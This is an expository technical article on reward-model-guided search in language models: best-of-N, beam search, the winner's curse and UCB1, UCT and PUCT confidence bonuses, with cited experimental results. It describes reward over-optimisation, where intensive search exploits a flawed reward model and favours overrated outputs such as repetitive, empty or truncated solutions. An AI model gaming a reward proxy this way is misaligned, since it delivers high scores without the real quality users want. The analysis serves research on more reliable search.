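# Optimistic upper-confidence scoring of learned reward models in language-model search

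## How search with a learned reward model goes wrong

A large language model's first attempt at a hard problem is often wrong. One remedy is to generate many attempts and keep the best. This is easy when a program can check the answers, as with computer-checked proofs. Otherwise, a second trained network has to score the attempts. It is called a reward model because its score stands in for the reward a good answer would earn. Reward models make mistakes, and a search encounters more of them as it considers more candidates. Optimistic upper-confidence scoring, which adjusts the scores for the reward model's uncertainty, is one proposed defence.

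### Proposing, scoring and keeping

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into four parts. A language model, the proposer, writes candidate reasoning steps, and a reward model scores them. A search algorithm selects which candidates to extend within a fixed computing budget, and an extractor takes the final answer from the chosen text. Developers train both models beforehand and keep them fixed during the search.

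Most of this work uses a process reward model (PRM), which scores a solution after every step instead of only at the end. Developers build one by adding an output layer to a language model so that it produces a number between 0 and 1, then training it on solutions whose steps are labeled "good" or "bad". People assign some of the labels, and others come from a cheaper automatic method, in which a program continues the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the known answer.

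The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, in which the proposer writes N complete solutions independently and the system returns the one with the highest score. Beam search uses the scores before the solutions are complete. At each step, the proposer writes several continuations of every partial solution, and the search keeps a fixed number (the beam width) of the highest-scoring ones and deletes the rest. Monte Carlo tree search keeps a whole tree of partial solutions, completes some of them, and uses the scores of the completed solutions to decide where to grow the tree next, so it can return to a branch it had left. Choosing by the plain score, as best-of-N and ordinary beam search do, is called greedy selection.

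The user wants a high true reward, not just a high score from the reward model. For a mathematics problem, the true reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a partial solution, it is the probability of reaching the right answer from there. The true reward is usually unavailable during the search. Over-optimisation means searching so hard for a high score that the true reward levels off or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect, using a larger "gold" model's score as the true reward. As selection against the learned reward model became stronger, the gold score typically rose at first and then fell.

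The amount of training data strongly affects where the rise ends. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the reward model and K measures how far selection has shifted the output away from what the proposer usually writes. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N. Once K passes log M, further search adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

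### Two kinds of error

A candidate is overrated if its score is above its true reward and underrated if its score is below. Search goes wrong when it keeps overrated candidates or discards underrated ones. In an example Song and colleagues give from MATH, a set of competition problems, a PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct alternative, so greedy selection picks the wrong step. The two errors often occur together because places in a beam are limited, and any step that displaces a sound one must have outscored it. They still need opposite corrections, since fixing the first means lowering a score and fixing the second means raising one.

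How much harm each kind of error does depends on the search method. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, calculate the effects for best-of-N with a scorer that only passes or fails each solution. Let p be the share of the proposer's solutions that are correct, and α the share of wrong solutions that the scorer passes. If the scorer passes every correct solution, the chance of a correct pick approaches p/(p + (1 − p)α) as N grows. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, extra samples cannot raise accuracy above about 68%. Failing correct solutions does less harm, because accuracy still climbs towards 100%, only more slowly, as long as the scorer never passes a wrong one.

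Most of the process reward models (PRMs) that Agrawal and colleagues list pass wrong steps more often than they fail correct ones. On PRMBench, a benchmark of labelled reasoning steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passes 69.3% of wrong steps and fails only 4.3% of correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, a public set of labelled solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. GenPRM-7B has the opposite bias, passing 26% of wrong steps and failing 48% of correct ones. Training can reduce one error while increasing the other. Agrawal and colleagues' method reduced the share of wrong steps that the Qwen model passes from 69.3% to 47.1%, but increased the share of correct steps it fails from 4.3% to 12.7%.

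The best-of-N theorem does not cover pruning, which makes rejecting a sound solution more harmful. Best-of-N can reject one sound solution and still choose another from the pool, but when beam search drops a partial solution, it also loses every solution that could have continued from it. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a beam search that ranks partial solutions by the language model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. Once the search has dropped the best beginning, accurate scoring of later steps cannot recover it. In a hard case constructed in the paper, the search loses the right answer at least half of the time unless the number of samples per step grows with the square of the right token's rarity. The paper's ranking signal is not a PRM, but pruning is irreversible whichever scorer is used.

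### Why the winning score is too high

When a search picks the candidate with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, even if the reward model is right on average. Suppose that every candidate is worth 0.5 and that each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. A randomly chosen candidate scores 0.5 on average. The best score averages about 0.65 among 10 candidates and about 0.75 among 100, although the chosen candidate is still worth 0.5.

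The excess is the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.54 for 10, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. Many derivations replace it with √(2 ln n), which gives 3.03 for 100 draws. Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this approximation is accurate only for large n. Statisticians call the effect the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse.

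The overstatement can be large in practice. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points, because a larger test is less noisy. Scoring a text repeatedly with a frozen reward model does not reduce the error in this way, because the model gives the same text the same score every time. The "noise" in the worked example is really a set of fixed errors that differ from text to text.

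This inflation makes the winning score unreliable, but it does not by itself make the choice worse. If the candidates' true rewards also vary, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, half of the winner's apparent lead is real. The best of 10 candidates then scores about 0.72 and has a true reward of about 0.61, while the best of 100 scores about 0.85 and has a true reward of about 0.68. The gap between score and true reward widens with more candidates, but the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues prove this for independent, normally distributed errors, and conclude that the declines in their data must have another cause.

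One such cause is a rare kind of text that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the earlier candidates worth 0.5 is instead worth only 0.2 but scores 0.9. The chance that a pool contains at least one of these overrated candidates rises from about 10% with 10 candidates to about 63% with 100, and when one is present it nearly always gets the highest score. The expected true reward therefore falls from about 0.5 for a single draw to 0.47 for the best of 10 and 0.31 for the best of 100.

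Text that a reward model overrates is often out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the reward model's training data. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first judged a PaLM 2 model's output with a process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K, whose solutions come from GPT-4. Even best-of-N exploited this PRM easily, and they suspect this was because the two models write differently. They then trained a PRM on PaLM 2's own solutions. Intensive search still found solutions that the new PRM overrated, including some that trailed off into repetitive, empty steps and some that were only one or two steps long.

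### What wider search did in experiments

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, convert the inflation of scores into a limit on beam width. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Their pool of n candidates contains one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. The correct one is better by a margin Δ, and every score carries independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise. The wrong ones get n − 1 draws between them, and the luckiest gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). When that gain exceeds Δ, the best-looking wrong candidate outscores the correct one on average. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

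n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

In the paper's version of beam search, each of k surviving solutions gets k continuations, so the pool holds k² candidates and the maximum useful width is √n̂, rounded down. Because n̂ is an exponential, this width is very sensitive to the quality of the scorer. With σ = 0.1, the maximum useful width is 1 for a margin of 0.1, which means no selection. It rises to 2 for a margin of 0.2 and 9 for a margin of 0.3.

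Their guarantee ends at this limit, but accuracy does not necessarily fall beyond it. Under the model's assumptions, the correct candidate is still more likely to get the top score than any particular wrong one, so choosing the top scorer beats picking at random, whatever the size of the pool. As in the best-of-N examples, it can do worse than a random pick only if scoring errors systematically favour wrong answers.

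Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers, a PRM and perplexity, on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the language model that wrote it, and it needs no extra training. The tests used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, beam widths from 1 to 4 and three random seeds. Going from width 1 to width 4 with the PRM raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. With perplexity, the changes were +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points. The standard errors at width 4 ran as high as 3.4 points, so the two drops with perplexity are suggestive at most. The deciding margins can be small. In one logged biology question, a wrong path outscored a correct one by only 0.009.

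These results fit the formula but test it only weakly. Neither Δ nor σ can be observed directly, so Dalal and colleagues estimated each scorer's limit from the same accuracy curves it is supposed to explain. They also stopped at width 4, because one subject with one seed already took about a week on one GPU, and they saw no turning point for the PRM in that range.

Snell and colleagues used much larger search budgets, up to 256 generations per question on MATH, and found that more search could lower accuracy. Beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets but often did worse than it at large ones. Beam search's accuracy fell as the budget grew on the easiest two-fifths of the questions, though it stayed ahead of best-of-N on moderately hard ones. The most aggressive method, which simulated several further steps before scoring each candidate, generally did worst for the amount of computation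 it used.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) offers the broadest comparison for tree search itself. It measures the accuracy of the final chosen answer on 23 mathematics benchmarks, but uses only one pair of models, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generating candidates and its companion PRM scoring them.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
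|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.8–71.9% | 202–210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0–48.1% | 652–680 |

Greedy best-first search, which always extends the top-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, clearly failed, completing little more than half of its solutions. The differences in accuracy among the other three methods are not statistically significant, although the search methods among them used two and a half to eleven times as many tokens as best-of-8. Monte Carlo tree search appears to trail best-of-8 only because of MMLU-STEM, where it scored 31.7% against 74.0%. Its average over the remaining 22 benchmarks is slightly higher than that of best-of-8.

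The PRM is also a bottleneck. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of the problems, about 7 points above the accuracy achieved when the PRM chose among them. The PRM's scores are less reliable earlier in a solution. Their correlation with final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps before the end, and it was lower on benchmarks outside the PRM's training data. This puts beam search at a disadvantage to best-of-8, because beam search has to rely on early scores, while best-of-8 can use the final one.

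Cinquin and colleagues note that a PRM may overvalue poor partial solutions and undervalue good ones, but their accuracy figures do not separate the two errors. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, come closer to separating them, and attribute the failures of search to undervaluing good partial solutions. They compare beam search with repeated sampling, in which the proposer writes complete solutions independently, without guidance from a reward model. They measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final solution is correct. Higher coverage does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because the system may fail to pick out the correct solution.

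The proposers were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems came from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Some runs used a PRM, and others used an outcome value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution and needs only final answers for training. In every pairing, search started well ahead but ended behind. In one comparison, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points when each method produced a single solution, was already behind at 16 solutions, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32. Beam search lost even though it examined eight candidate steps for every path it kept.

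The deficit was larger on harder problems and on unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues withheld one difficulty level of MATH from training and then tested on it. On Level 4 problems, the outcome value model's deficit at 32 solutions grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points, while the PRM's grew only from 43.8 to 46.1. Most of the PRM's deficit was therefore present even on familiar problems.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the failed searches of the outcome value model. At each step they continued every partial solution several times, 4 on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and counted it as valid if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had valid partial solutions available and discarded all of them. This probably overstates the share somewhat, since a single lucky continuation is enough to make a partial solution count as valid. A second experiment supports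 the diagnosis. When they replaced strict ranking with random sampling that favoured high scores, valid partial solutions survived selection 1.6 to 11.8 points more often, with the largest gains on the withheld difficulty levels.

Random selection keeps some candidates that the reward model underrates, but without identifying which ones are underrated. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward model's uncertainty might show where its rankings are wrong. The relevant kind is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data.

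### The proposed defence

Song and colleagues propose scoring each candidate with several sampled versions of the reward model, averaging the scores, and adding a bonus for uncertainty. In their theorem, the bonus is √(2 ln t / K) at step t with K sampled scores. The sum is an upper confidence bound, and selecting candidates by it is meant to keep sound but unfamiliar steps that the search would have dropped based on their plain scores.

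A bonus for uncertain candidates at first seems likely to encourage the exploitation it is meant to prevent. A candidate wins a wide search partly because the reward model happens to overestimate it, and the largest errors are likely to occur where the model is least certain. In the MATH example, the wrong step that scored 0.85 was also the more uncertain one. Its sampled scores had a variance of 0.032, against 0.001 for the correct step, so a bonus proportional to their spread would increase its lead. Dalal and colleagues also start from the inflated scores of winning candidates, but they suggest the opposite correction, which is to estimate the inflation and subtract it from the top score. They have not yet tested this.

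## The square-root confidence bonus in bandit problems

The bonus √(2 ln t / n) comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and learns about an option only by choosing it. In that setting, a bonus for uncertainty does not favour overrated options for long, because choosing one gives new evidence of its true value.

### Arms, pulls and regret

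The name "bandit problem" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, or arms, and has T pulls to divide among them. Each arm pays out at random around its own fixed average, unknown to the gambler, and each pull reveals only that arm's payout. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who treats a series of patients and never finds out how a patient would have responded to a different treatment.

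Regret is the reward the gambler loses by not always pulling the best arm, calculated from the arms' true means rather than the payouts received. Let Δᵢ be the gap between the best arm's true mean and that of arm i, and let Nᵢ be the number of times the gambler pulls arm i. The regret is the sum of Δᵢ × Nᵢ over all arms. If two arms have true means of 0.6 and 0.4, 30 pulls of the worse arm give a regret of 6. To keep regret low, a method has to limit how often it pulls each inferior arm.

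Greedy selection, which always pulls the arm with the best average so far, can fail badly. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, arm 1 always pays 0.5, while arm 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. The gambler tries each arm once. With probability 1/4, arm 2 pays 0, and from then on a greedy gambler pulls only arm 1, earning 0.25 less per pull than arm 2 would pay on average. The estimate for arm 2 stays at 0 because only another pull of that arm could raise it. Greedy selection would work if every round revealed the payouts of all the arms.

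A simple remedy is to pull a random arm some of the time. If the share of random pulls is constant, regret still grows in proportion to T. Foster and Rakhlin show that choosing the share based on T reduces this growth to roughly T^(2/3). Random pulls are still wasteful because they go to hopeless arms as often as promising ones.

### Deriving the bonus

Lai and Robbins introduced the optimistic approach in 1985, but their score for an arm depended on the whole sequence of its rewards and was generally hard to compute. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a much simpler rule, UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1. The gambler first pulls each arm once, and after that always pulls the arm with the highest value of

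x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

Here x̄ is the arm's average reward so far, n is the number of times the gambler has pulled that arm, and t is the total number of pulls across all arms.

The bonus follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. Take n independent samples between 0 and 1 with true mean μ. The probability that their average falls short of μ by c or more is at most

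exp(−2nc²)

With c = √(2 ln t / n), the exponent becomes −4 ln t, so the probability is at most t⁻⁴, or about 1 in 7 million after 52 pulls. The average plus the bonus is therefore almost certainly at least as high as the true mean, which makes it an upper confidence bound. The same limit applies to the probability that the average exceeds the true mean by the bonus or more.

The failure probability is set as low as t⁻⁴ because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed number of pulls n, whereas under UCB1 that number depends on earlier payouts. Auer and colleagues deal with this by adding up the failure probabilities for every possible pair of pull counts, one for the best arm and one for an inferior arm. At time t there are at most t² such pairs, so the total is at most 2t⁻². Summed over all t, this is at most π²/3, or about 3.3. With a failure probability of t⁻² instead of t⁻⁴, the same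 sum would grow without limit.

Pulling an arm four times as often halves its bonus, other things being equal. But if the gambler stops pulling an arm, its bonus grows slowly with ln t, by about 41% between t = 100 and t = 10,000. UCB1 therefore never permanently stops pulling any arm. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, it returns to arm 2 after only three pulls of arm 1, when the scores are about 1.67 for arm 2 and 1.46 for arm 1.

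Early on, the bonus can outweigh the average rewards. No reward exceeds 1, so a bonus above 1 is larger than any possible average. At t = 100, an arm needs 10 pulls before its bonus drops below 1.

The constant inside the square root depends on the kind of noise. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) assumes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 and uses √(2 ln(T²/δ) / n), where T is the planned number of pulls and δ sets the level of confidence. Rewards between 0 and 10 would need a UCB1 bonus ten times as large. In each case the bonus is divided by √n, because the typical error of an average shrinks at that rate.

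### How new samples correct an overrated arm

Suppose that every arm's average is within one bonus of its true mean. The best arm's true mean is then no higher than its own upper bound. That upper bound is no higher than the upper bound of the arm the gambler pulls, since UCB1 selects the highest. The pulled arm's upper bound, finally, is at most two bonuses above its true mean. Putting these together gives

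(best true mean) − (true mean of the pulled arm) ≤ 2√(2 ln t / n)

where n is the pull count of the pulled arm. Foster and Rakhlin conclude that one of two things must happen at every pull. Either the arm is nearly as good as the best one and the pull costs little, or the arm's bonus is still large, in which case the pull makes it smaller. An arm can be a costly mistake only a limited number of times.

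Suppose UCB1 takes over at t = 52 from another method that pulled arm A 2 times, with a mean payout of 0.9, and arm B 50 times, with a mean of 0.6. A's first two payouts were lucky, and its payouts after the switch average 0.4.

| Total pulls (t) | Pulls of A | Mean of A | Bonus of A | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.99 | 2.89 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
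| 70 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 76 | 26 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.016 | 1.016 |

At t = 76, B's score is higher than A's by less than 0.001, so UCB1 switches to B. If the gambler had instead kept pulling A until t = 90, and A's mean had fallen to 0.4 over its 40 pulls, the scores would have been about 0.87 for A and 1.02 for B.

At first, the bonus made things worse by widening the overrated arm's lead from 0.3 to almost 1.9, which is the worry about adding a bonus to a reward model's scores. The new payouts corrected this. If they had all been 0.9 as well, A would still have led at t = 76, by about 1.48 to 1.02, and the gambler would have kept pulling it most of the time. Shrinking the bonus removes only the extra credit for uncertainty, so correcting the error in the average requires accurate new samples.

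### How much regret remains

The inequality above also limits how often UCB1 pulls an inferior arm. While the confidence bounds hold, an arm with gap Δ can win only if Δ is no larger than two bonuses, which means that n is at most 8 ln t / Δ². Beyond that count, the gambler pulls it only when a confidence bound fails. Auer and colleagues show that the expected number of pulls of such an arm is at most 8 ln T / Δ² plus 1 + π²/3, or about 4.3. Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives

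expected regret after T pulls ≤ Σ (8 ln T / Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

where the first sum covers only the inferior arms. For two arms with means of 0.6 and 0.4, the bound is about 369 for 10,000 pulls and 553 for a million. Random pulling would lose 1,000 and 100,000. Lai and Robbins had already shown that regret has to grow at least logarithmically, so UCB1 has the best possible kind of growth, although not the best constant.

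The first term becomes very large when an arm is almost as good as the best one, even though each pull of that arm adds almost no regret. Chen and colleagues therefore also prove a bound that does not depend on the gaps. With m arms, regret grows no faster than √(mT), apart from a logarithmic factor, and no method can do much better in the worst case. This bound weakens as the number of arms grows, and it guarantees nothing when there are more arms than pulls.

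The logarithmic bound is also uninformative for short runs. In the two-arm example, a gambler with 100 pulls can lose at most 20, but the bound is 185. It does not drop below the worst possible loss until about 1,460 pulls, more than five times the largest search budget per question that Snell and colleagues used.

Actual regret is usually well below the bound. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, approximate UCB1 using the fact that it keeps all the arms' scores roughly equal, since pulling the highest-scoring arm shrinks its bonus. Solving for equal scores in the two-arm example gives about 310 pulls of the worse arm in the first 10,000, for a regret of 62. UCB1 helps only modestly in a short run. Over 100 pulls, the same calculation gives 29 pulls of the worse arm and a regret of about 6, compared with 10 for random pulling.

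UCB1's bonus allows for the noisiest rewards possible between 0 and 1. Auer and colleagues also tried a version, UCB1-TUNED, whose bonus shrinks when an arm's observed payouts vary little. They tested the rules on seven sets of 2 or 10 arms, with 100 runs of 100,000 pulls each. UCB1-TUNED did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every experiment, though they could not prove a regret bound for it. Random exploration at a carefully tuned, decreasing rate almost always performed best, but its performance degraded quickly when the rate was poorly tuned.

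Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Bayesian version of the bonus, which is a multiple of the standard deviation of the gambler's belief about an arm's mean. For normally distributed rewards and no prior information, that standard deviation is the standard deviation of the arm's payouts divided by √n, where n is the number of payouts. The bonus therefore depends on the spread of the payouts but shrinks as they accumulate, whereas the plain standard deviation of a set of scores settles at a fixed value as more scores are added.

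### Errors that remain in the averages

Adaptive sampling corrects an arm's average more reliably after lucky early pulls than after unlucky ones. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with greedy selection. Two arms each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability. The gambler pulls each once and gives the third pull to the arm that did better, or to arm 1 in a tie. If arm 1 starts with a 1, it always gets the third pull, and its average falls from 1 to an expected 0.75. If it starts with a 0, it gets another pull only when arm 2 also paid 0, and otherwise its average stays at 0. Overall, arm 1's expected average is 0.4375, although its true mean is 0.5.

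Nie and colleagues prove that this downward bias affects a wide class of methods, including one in the UCB family. The confidence bonus reduces the bias by sending the gambler back to unlucky arms. In their simulations with three arms, the bias in the best arm's average soon disappeared under the UCB method but persisted under greedy selection. But when several arms tie for best, Wang and colleagues find that the bias under UCB1, measured in standard errors, shrinks only as 1/√(ln T).

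When a gambler finally picks the arm with the highest average, that choice biases the estimate upwards, for the same reason that the best score in a large pool of candidates is inflated. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that this effect and the downward bias described above can combine to leave the estimate either too low or too high.

### What the proof assumes

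The regret bound for UCB1 depends on several conditions, some of which are easier to relax than others.

- Each pull returns a fresh sample. The bonus treats n as a measure of evidence. If the gambler read the same payout twice, n would go up and the bonus would go down, but the gambler would have learned nothing.
- The samples are unbiased measurements of the true reward. Hoeffding's inequality keeps an average close to the mean of whatever the pulls return. If they return a reward model's scores, the theorem limits the loss of average score, which may differ from the loss of true reward. Biased, heavy-tailed or corrupted feedback calls for other methods.
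- The samples are independent. Auer and colleagues show that this can be weakened. Payouts of different arms may depend on each other, and for a single arm it is enough that the expected next payout always equals the true mean, whatever the earlier payouts were.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Similar bounds hold for unbounded rewards if extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, provided that the bonus matches the scale of the noise.
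- The arms are fixed. The gambler chooses from the same finite set throughout, and no arm's true mean changes. A search that grows a tree of text keeps adding new options, and the value of a branch can change as the search below it improves, so tree versions of the rule need their own analysis.
- The aim is low cumulative regret. Every pull counts, including the early ones that the gambler makes only to learn.

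The last condition fits a doctor, whose every patient matters, better than a language-model search, where usually only the final answer counts. Low regret still leads to a good final choice with enough pulls. Chen and colleagues describe a simple method of picking one of the T rounds at random and keeping that round's choice. The expected loss is then the expected regret divided by T. In the two-arm example, that is at most 0.037 after 10,000 pulls, but after 100 pulls the bound gives no useful guarantee. Choosing once from a fixed dataset is a different problem, because there are no later samples to reveal a mistake.

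## Confidence bonuses in trees of generated text

At each branching point in a tree of partial solutions, the search has to choose which of several continuations to examine next. Monte Carlo tree search treats each of these choices as a separate bandit problem. The upper-confidence formula applies with small changes, but a visit to a piece of text can be much weaker evidence than a payout from a slot machine.

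### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

The root of the tree is the question. Every other node is a partial solution, one step longer than its parent. The search keeps a visit count and an average value for each node, and updates them in rounds of four stages:

1. Select. Starting at the root, the search moves to the child with the highest sum of average value and bonus, and repeats this until it reaches a node without children.
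2. Expand. The language model writes several possible next steps, which become the children of that node.
3. Evaluate. The search obtains a value for the node it has reached. It can complete the solution and score the result, which is called a rollout, or ask a value network, a model trained to predict the final reward from an unfinished solution.
4. Back up. The search adds one visit to every node on the path and includes the new value in their averages.

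Suppose that after 10 rounds step A has 6 visits and an average value of 0.70, step B has 3 visits and an average of 0.60, and step C has 1 visit and a value of 0.40. With UCB1's bonus their scores are 1.58, 1.84 and 2.55, so the search tries C next. If the value network gives one of C's continuations a value of 0.8, C's average rises to 0.60. Its score falls to 2.15 because it now has two visits, but it is still the highest.

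AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, made the version with a value network famous. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to language models, with a value network that does the same job as a process reward model (PRM). After a set number of rounds, the search picks the next step at random, favouring steps with many visits, and restarts from that step. It cannot return to the steps it passed over, so the visit counts determine the answer as well as the exploration.

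### The UCT and PUCT rules

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced the rule known as UCT, short for "UCB applied to trees". It selects the child with the highest value of

average value + 2C √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the child, and C is a constant. The total number of pulls in UCB1 has become the parent's visit count, and the pulls of one arm have become the child's. With C = 1/√2, the bonus is exactly UCB1's √(2 ln N / n).

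The constant may need to be larger in a tree, because a step's average payoff drifts as the search below it improves. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that suitable constants still exist if the tree's depth is limited. Under their conditions, the error in the root's estimated value shrinks in proportion to ln N / N, and the probability of choosing a wrong first step goes to zero.

AlphaZero uses a different rule, PUCT:

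average value + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P, the prior, is the probability that a trained network gives a move before any search. In text, it is the language model's probability for the step. The PUCT bonus shrinks roughly as 1/n, so quadrupling a step's visits, n, cuts it to about a quarter, whereas UCT's bonus would halve. The PUCT bonus also grows faster when the search stops visiting a step. As visits to the parent rise from 100 to 10,000, it grows tenfold, compared with 41% for UCT.

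The basic PUCT rule has no logarithm. In AlphaZero's successor MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), c grows logarithmically, but only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 visits. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still uses PUCT with a constant c of 1.5 and searches 300 to 800 visits per move.

PUCT's bonus is a heuristic, not a confidence bound. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) describes it as handcrafted and, at most, loosely inspired by bandits. The paper proves that the resulting shares of visits approximate the policy that maximises average value minus a penalty for straying from the prior. The penalty's weight falls roughly as 1/√N. PUCT therefore pulls the search towards moves the network already favours, and the values override that preference only gradually.

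PUCT can leave an improbable step unexamined for a long time. Suppose that a node has two possible next steps with prior probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, that the exploration constant c is 1.25, and that unvisited steps start with a value of 0, as in MuZero. If the favoured step keeps averaging 0.6, PUCT does not try the other one until the parent has 128 visits. UCB1 would try both steps before repeating either. Game programs partly compensate by adding random noise to the prior at the root.

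### A version for circuit design

Some language-model searches combine the two rules. EXPLORE, a system that Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLORE*, built to design power converters, writes a circuit as a sequence of tokens and searches over them. Its rule, P-UCB, selects the child with the highest value of

average reward + c × p × √(ln N / n)

where p is the language model's probability for the token. It has PUCT's prior but UCT's logarithm and square root. For a parent with 100 visits and a step with a probability of 0.25, the three bonuses compare as follows, with UCB1's constant for UCT, c = 4 for P-UCB and c = 1.25 for PUCT.

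| Visits to the step | UCT | P-UCB | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 2.15 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 49 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Each round of EXPLORE follows the usual four stages. After selecting a node, it accepts any next token to which the language model gives a probability of at least 0.99, since such tokens are mostly required by the notation rather than design choices. When no token reaches that threshold, it adds the three most probable tokens as children. It then has the language model complete the circuit, runs the result in an electrical simulator and computes a reward between 0 and 1 from how closely the voltage and efficiency match the user's targets. When the search ends, it returns the circuit with the highest reward.

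Zhou and colleagues tested EXPLORE on 100 target specifications for six-component circuits, generating up to 100 circuits for each. EXPLORE met the targets to within 0.01 on 65% of them. Sampling circuits independently and keeping the best in simulation succeeded on 33%, and a tree search that ignored the language model's probabilities succeeded on 31%. EXPLORE also outperformed a version that used P-UCB without skipping the near-certain tokens, so the probabilities do not explain the whole gap. A smaller bonus (c = 1) made faster progress in the first rounds, but c = 4 ended with the highest success rate.

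### What a visit count measures

In all three formulas, n represents the amount of evidence about a step. Whether it is a good measure of that evidence depends on how the search evaluates nodes.

Confidence bonuses work best when the search can check a rollout's final answer. If the language model completes a partial solution at random and a checker marks the answer right or wrong, the result is a new, unbiased sample of the partial solution's true reward. Ten such visits to a step are like ten pulls of a bandit arm. EXPLORE is close to this case because its simulator measures what the user wants. Simulating the same circuit twice would add nothing, but each new circuit gives new evidence about its branch.

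A frozen value network gives the same text the same score every time. If it gives 0.9 to a finished but wrong answer, the average is still 0.9 after 50 visits, but the bonus has shrunk as if 50 independent observations had confirmed the score. A search like that of Feng and colleagues has this problem when it returns to a finished answer and no checker is available, because a trained reward model then supplies the final score.

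Further visits to an unfinished solution can still add information, because the network scores new descendants. If it gives a flawed step 0.9 but scores the next three continuations at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.45, the step's average falls to about 0.56 after four visits. This correction depends on the network scoring the continuations more accurately than it scored the step. It may not do so, because every continuation contains the flawed step and the network may miss the flaw again.

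The search also returns more often to descendants with high scores, so a step's average moves towards the score of its best-scoring descendant. With true rewards, this is the convergence that Kocsis and Szepesvári proved, and it gives the right value because a step is worth as much as the best solution it leads to. With a frozen reward model, the same theorem implies convergence to the answer with the highest score, so a longer search finds that answer more reliably even if it is overrated.

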